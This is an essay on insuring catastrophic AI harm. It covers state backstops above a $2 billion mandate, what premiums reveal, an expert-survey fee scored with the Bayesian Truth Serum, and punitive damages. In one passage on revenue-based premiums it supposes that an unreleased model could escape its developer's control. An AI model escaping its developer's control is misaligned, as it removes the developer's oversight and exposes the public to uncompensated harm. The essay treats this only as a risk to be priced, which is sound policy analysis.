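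A $2 billion mandate might still indirectly reduce the chance of such disasters. Trout expects that precautions against insurable catastrophes will often also work against larger ones. The state layer adds nothing to that effect unless it has its own conditions or fees.

### Where the law stands

Tran reports that the European Union considered an AI Liability Directive but never adopted it. The proposal and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive both responded to how hard it is for people harmed by AI to prove a claim. Easier proof would help victims win in court, but it would not ensure that a developer could pay a very large award.

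Legislators in New York and California have moved to define catastrophic harm from AI in law, through New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Such definitions could help an insurance mandate, because insurers have to know which events their policies cover. Trout is more sceptical of another California bill, SB 813, which would set up private oversight bodies. Developers and insurers already offer some protection against small and medium AI accidents, so Trout sees less reason for the state to intervene in that cover than in catastrophic cover.

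Work on a state layer is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues called their discussion of AI catastrophes preliminary and listed a government backstop among the options that deserve more study.

Any legislature considering a backstop would have to justify using public money to support private companies. Tran notes that governments compensate people for vaccine injuries partly because vaccination benefits everyone, and doubts that this reasoning extends easily to AI. The harm may also occur abroad. If an American developer's model disabled hospitals in Europe and Asia, a US backstop would require American taxpayers to compensate foreign victims. If the backstop covered only harm inside the United States, those victims could collect no more than the developer and its insurers were able to pay.

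## How a state layer would change what AI premiums reveal

An opponent of a state layer for AI could argue that it would strip premiums of their information about catastrophes. The argument has four premises:

1. Without a backstop, AI premiums would reflect the worst outcomes.
2. A backstop would remove that information.
3. No other source could supply it.
4. Decisions about AI would be worse without it.

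Cyber insurance gives good reason to doubt that AI premiums would reflect the worst outcomes, because cyber insurers have avoided pricing catastrophes even without a government backstop.

### What insurers would price without a backstop

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. It hoped insurers would learn which security measures worked and charge less to customers who used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this mostly failed. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could confirm that a company required a second proof of identity at login but not that it had left some old accounts without it. Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before.

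Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, expect AI to be at least as hard to price. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they note that companies don't have to report many AI incidents. If a criminal uses an AI tool to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Insurers that tried to examine AI systems closely would also face pressure from brokers and customers to make the process less demanding.

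In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic controls. Insurers can also test an AI system cheaply by attacking it themselves, which they could not do with a nuclear reactor. More importantly, Trout argues that even crude premiums restrain activity, because they rise with a company's size and how widely it deploys its products.

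Suppose insurers charge every developer 1 percent of revenue. A developer with revenue of $16 billion pays $160 million a year, and would pay another $160 million if its revenue doubled. This makes growth more expensive, but a careful developer pays the same as a reckless one with equal revenue. The premium therefore reveals each developer's revenue, which outsiders could have found in its accounts.

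Revenue is also a poor measure of catastrophic danger. An unreleased model earns nothing, but someone could steal it, or it could escape its developer's control. A premium based on revenue would leave out those risks.

Total cyber insurance premiums have been about right, according to Trout's 2025 article. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but the industry's loss ratio was only 32.4 percent. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic and the sudden move to remote work. Schwarcz and Wolff say the surge in ransomware claims began in 2019, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

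These loss ratios suggest that insurers can price the cyber risks they agree to cover, but they are weak evidence about catastrophes. Trout notes that cyber policies exclude many catastrophic scenarios or set low limits on them. Schwarcz and Wolff give attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure as examples, and add that insurers have asked the government for a backstop.

Insurers have started to exclude AI in the same way. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) calls this regulating "by withdrawal", because the exclusions set no standard that a company could meet to get cover.

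A premium can also leave out a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. Trout reports that the price O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold after the September 2001 attacks. Life insurers, who model epidemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers do reasonably well once they know a risk exists, even if they know little about its size. Some AI catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, are now familiar enough to meet that condition, but insurers would still have to be willing to cover them.

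Premiums would not reflect the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. A higher chance of extinction would, if anything, slightly reduce an insurer's expected claims. Premiums would also not reflect how far a loss exceeds what the insurer can pay. An insurer with $20 billion loses $20 billion whether an accident does $100 billion or $10 trillion of harm, so its premium would be the same for either, even on a policy without a limit. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation is not feasible. If that is right, premiums would miss most of the expected harm under any scheme.

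### A $2 billion policy under a $200 billion cap

Suppose a law requires each developer to hold $2 billion of cover and caps its liability at $200 billion. The state pays whatever the developer owes between those amounts. If insurers charge 8 percent of the $2 billion limit each year, the middle of the range Trout heard from insurers for smaller limits, the annual premium is $160 million.

If insurers charge at least their expected claims, the chance of a loss above $2 billion is at most 8 percent a year. An outsider can infer nothing else about larger losses, so the expected loss in the state's layer could be anything from zero to $15.8 billion a year, which is 8 percent of $198 billion.

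Even an 8 percent rate could be almost entirely loading. In the British actuaries' example, the cost of capital alone was 9 percent of the limit, so an insurer with slightly cheaper capital could charge 8 percent for a policy on which it expected no claims.

The table assumes that the true chance of a loss above $2 billion is 1 in 100 a year and varies how quickly larger losses become rarer. The amounts are expected yearly losses, excluding accidents that cost less than $2 billion.

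| How much rarer a loss ten times as large is | Private policy, up to $2 billion | $2 billion to $20 billion | $20 billion to $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | $20 million | $18 million | $1.8 million |
| 10 times | $20 million | $46 million | $46 million |
| About 3 times | $20 million | $86 million | $274 million |

The private policy has the same expected claims in every row, while the state's expected cost ranges from about $20 million to $360 million a year.

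The state layer would remove price information only if insurers would otherwise have sold cover above $2 billion. Trout expects private cover to run out well below that, in which case the layer would displace no private price. If one company could eventually assemble $20 billion of cover, the most Trout thinks possible, the layer would displace a price for losses between $2 billion and $20 billion. Losses above $20 billion would have no private price with or without the layer.

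Now suppose insurers keep 10 percent of the losses between $2 billion and $20 billion, so they could lose up to another $1.8 billion. If they quote a separate rate of 3 percent for this share, its premium is $54 million a year. A loss above $20 billion would use up the whole share, so an outsider could infer that the chance of such a loss is at most 3 percent a year, instead of 8 percent. The upper bound on the expected loss in the $18 billion layer would fall from $1.44 billion a year to $540 million.

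The outsider would still struggle to tell which row of the table is right. Expected claims on the 10 percent share are $1.8 million in the first row and $8.6 million in the last. The difference is about 0.4 percent of the share's limit, much less than the gap between the 6 and 10 percent that Trout heard from insurers. If insurers added the share to their main premium without pricing it separately, the outsider couldn't pick out the difference in the $214 million total. Comparing two developers would be more useful, since much of the loading should be the same for both.

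Keeping a share would also give insurers a reason to study accidents of up to $20 billion, even if no one saw their prices. Trout argues that insurers with enough money at stake build models of how a catastrophe might happen, because they can't afford to wait for claims. But the share can't grow much larger, because ten percent of the whole state layer would be $19.8 billion for one developer, nearly all the cover Trout thinks a company could assemble.

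### A fee set by surveying experts

Other sources could supply some information about the losses that premiums leave out. Governments could publish official estimates or sell slices of their own layer, as Pool Re does with part of its risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for specified large AI disasters. Trout and colleagues doubt that such bonds would reveal much by themselves, because developers know far more than investors and someone would first have to make a costly assessment of the risk.

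Trout's 2024 proposal for an indemnity fee is meant to get that assessment from the people who know most. A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and experts would estimate the chances in a survey. It might ask how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster within a given time. Developers would have to take part before training a new frontier model, and the fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey, perhaps a year later.

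Nobody can reward these experts for accuracy, because a disaster with a 1-in-10,000 chance will almost certainly not happen before the government has to pay them. Trout suggests basing their pay on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

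The score has two parts:

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the expert's own answer. For each possible answer j, x̄ⱼ is the share of experts who gave it, yⱼ is the share this expert predicted, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions. Prelec allows the second part to have a different weight, but with equal weights all the experts' scores add up to zero.

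Suppose 30 of 100 experts say the chance that a training run causes a $100 billion disaster is closer to 1 in 1,000, and the other 70 say it is closer to 1 in 10,000.

| | High answer, 1 in 1,000 | Low answer, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave it | 30% | 70% |
| Share predicted by experts who answered high | 35% | 65% |
| Share predicted by experts who answered low | 15% | 85% |
| Geometric mean of all predictions | 19.3% | 78.4% |
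| Score for the answer | +0.44 | −0.11 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Total score of an expert who gave it | +0.43 | −0.19 |

The high answer was more common than people predicted, so the experts who gave it gain. An expert who believed the low figure still had good reason to answer honestly. This expert expected 15 percent of the others to answer high, and expected that group to predict that 35 percent would. This would pull the average prediction above 15 percent, making the high answer less common than predicted. The expert would therefore expect to earn 0.04 by answering low and lose 0.13 by answering high.

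Reporting honestly is therefore the best strategy for someone who expects most of the others to be honest and has no other stake in the result. Developers have another stake because they pay the fee. If the fee equals the average estimate multiplied by $100 billion, it comes to $37 million per training run for the answers in the table. A developer that believes the high figure but reports the low one cuts the fee by $0.9 million.

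Trout's first remedy is to increase the payments greatly. By the reasoning above, the developer expects to lose about 0.73 points by lying, so each point would have to be worth more than $1.2 million to outweigh the saving on one training run. If the developer does ten runs before the next survey, each point would have to be worth more than $12 million. Even at $1.2 million a point, an honest expert who gave the low answer would owe about $230,000. Few people would join such a survey, so the government would have to pay a large fee for taking part or use the high rate only for developers.

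The other remedy is to ignore a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. Trout thinks this could remove the conflict entirely, but it seems the developer could then exaggerate the risk to raise its competitors' fees. The score would still discourage this, and Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts.

Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose ten of the thirty experts who believe the high figure agree to report the low one and to predict an even split. The fee falls from $37 million to $28 million. On the first part of the score, the low answer now earns about 0.05 and the high answer about zero, so that part no longer favours the twenty who still answer high. The colluders lose about 0.58 points each because their predictions are bad and their answers score worse. At $1.2 million a point, this costs the ten about $7 million, but a developer saves $9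 million on a single training run and could reimburse them.

Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and bar participants from polling experts just before the survey. The ban matters because the method depends on participants not knowing one another's answers. If everyone knew that 30 percent would answer high, everyone would predict 30 percent and both answers would score zero. But researchers already publish large surveys of AI experts' views on catastrophic risk, and it is hard to see how a government could stop them.

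Even if everyone is honest, the experts may all be wrong for the same reason. The formula does not use actual outcomes, so the scores in the table would not change if the true chance were 1 in 100. A survey of the engineers behind the 1975 Reactor Safety Study would probably have produced an honest figure near 1 in 20,000, and their scores would not have shown whether they had underestimated the risk. The fee would therefore reflect expert opinion. That might well be the best available evidence about the worst disasters, but no respondent would lose money if the fee was too low.

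The proposed fee also has a weakness that Trout criticises in the old nuclear indemnity fee, which an operator could lower only by designing a smaller reactor. If the survey asks about an average model of a given size, a developer can lower its fee by using less computing power, but its own safety work lowers the fee only if experts hear about it and expect other developers to copy it. The government could ask about particular developers' models, but fewer experts would know enough to answer.

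### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil's alternative is to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that do happen and might have ended in catastrophe. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil explains that the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which makes the expected harm $1 billion. If it also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident of a related kind, punitive damages for that accident would have to be $100 billion for the developer to face the full $1 billion in expected liability. If the accident did $10 million of harm, the award would be 10,000 times the harm. If such accidents were ten times as common, the award would be $10 billion.

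Current US law would not allow this. Victims generally have to show malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, and courts have been reluctant to award high multiples of the actual harm, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The commentary argues that these limits fit badly with the purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter people when compensation alone would not. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil calls for changing the law on both negligence and punitive damages.

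Many developers could not pay an award of $100 billion, so it would also recreate the problem it is meant to solve. Each award has to be larger when warnings are rarer, and some disasters may come with no warning at all. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability handles such risks badly.

Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without making disasters less likely. If a developer halves the chance of the smaller accident while the disaster remains as likely, its expected punitive damages fall from $1 billion to $500 million. Weil acknowledges this problem in the same post on tort law and answers that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks move together. An accident would then lead to a small award if preventing it would do little to reduce the risk of disaster. This seems right in principle, but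 courts would have to estimate how an accident that just happened relates to a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Punitive damages have an advantage over the survey fee because they fall on the developer whose system failed, and the court has an actual failure to examine. In theory, they could also add information to premiums, because an insurer covering them would have to consider how often small accidents might point to large ones. But some US states do not let insurers cover punitive damages, and in the others the $2 billion limit would exclude most of the award. In the example, the insurer's expected claims would include only $20 million of the $1 billion.

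### Whether decisions would be worse

A premium can affect decisions by informing outsiders and by costing the developer money. The state layer in the example removes little of the information. With or without the layer, a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run would know that the chance of a $2 billion accident was below 8 percent, but knowing this would be almost no help.

The effect on the developer's incentives could be much larger. Suppose a precaution removes a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $200 billion accident, preventing $20 million of expected harm a year. With a $2 billion policy and a state layer above it, insurers save $200,000 a year in expected claims, which is the most the developer could gain through a lower premium. If insurers keep 10 percent of the next layer, they save $380,000. A developer with $100 billion of assets and no state behind it would save $10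 million. The main argument against a free state layer for a rich developer is therefore that the state would pay for losses the developer could have paid for itself.

Trout claimed in 2024 that a cap far above $200 billion would reduce activity without increasing care. This assumes that further liability would hardly change safety spending. The 2025 article repeats the idea without a figure, and neither source gives data for it.

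Raising a developer's liability above $200 billion can still increase its safety spending. Suppose a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, and each $10 million spent on safety halves the remaining chance. If the developer would owe $200 billion for the disaster, it is worth spending $40 million, which reduces the chance to 1 in 16,000. Another $10 million would save only about $6 million in expected liability. If the developer would owe $2 trillion and could pay it, it is worth spending $70 million, which reduces the chance to 1 in 128,000, one-eighth of the chance under the smaller liability.

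If only four such measures existed, the developer would buy all of them when facing $200 billion in liability, and any further liability would change nothing. Trout's claim therefore depends on developers running out of useful precautions, which is hard to believe while researchers still disagree about what works. A better reason to believe the claim is that few developers could pay $200 billion, so most would be judgment-proof. Weil's Noema article *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* also raises this problem. The problem is a reason to charge developers beforehand, as Trout's fee would, but it doesn't show that they would ignore the charge.

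Experience with nuclear power can't settle this. American reactor owners have never faced liability near $200 billion, and Japanese owners, whose liability was unlimited, may have expected a rescue.

Trout's concession that higher liability would reduce activity may matter more than the claim about safety. In 2024 Trout counted lower activity as a drawback, since frontier AI could bring large benefits to the public. The 2025 article argues that competition probably pushes developers to deploy products faster and more widely than is good for society, and defends crude premiums because they would slow deployment. If the later view is right, a $200 billion cap gives up some of the restraint that Trout wants premiums to provide.

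### Features that would keep premiums informative

A scheme with a state layer could still produce useful premiums for the losses that insurers share. The table lists features that would help and what an outsider could learn from each.

| Feature | What premiums would reveal |
|---|---|
| Insurers can't exclude catastrophes from the $2 billion policy | An upper bound on the chance of a $2 billion loss from any cause |
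| Insurers quote the top of the policy separately | A bound closer to the true chance of reaching the limit |
| Insurers keep and separately price 10 percent of the next layer | A bound on the chance of a loss above $20 billion |
| Insurers publish their expected claims beside the premium | How much of the price is loading |
| Insurers use the same tests for every developer | Which developers they consider more dangerous |

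Testing every developer the same way would do the most to answer Schwarcz and Wolff, because premiums could then vary with something other than revenue. The government test scores that Trout and colleagues propose would help, but they measure only what a model can do, so insurers would also need to test its developer's safeguards. Two developers with equally capable models might then pay $140 million and $180 million, and the $40 million difference would be more informative than either price.

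Better incident reporting would also make premiums more informative, and both sides of the dispute support it. California's S.B. 53 requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Its maximum penalty is $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, so the law will affect premiums almost entirely through the data it produces rather than through liability.

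The developer-owned mutual that Trout prefers for safety may set premiums that are a poor guide to risk. It would have no competitor, and its members would set their own premiums. It would probably charge too much at first and return the surplus later, as the nuclear pools did, so outsiders would need to know the refunds to interpret the premiums. Its members might also prefer to divide the cost by revenue to avoid arguing about who is most dangerous.

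An outside price would still be available if the mutual bought reinsurance. Trout and colleagues expect an AI mutual to work with ordinary reinsurers, as the nuclear utilities' mutual does. Reinsurers have no reason to favor a member, and they would lose money if they charged too little. The law could require the mutual to reinsure part of its cover separately for each developer and to publish the prices it paid.
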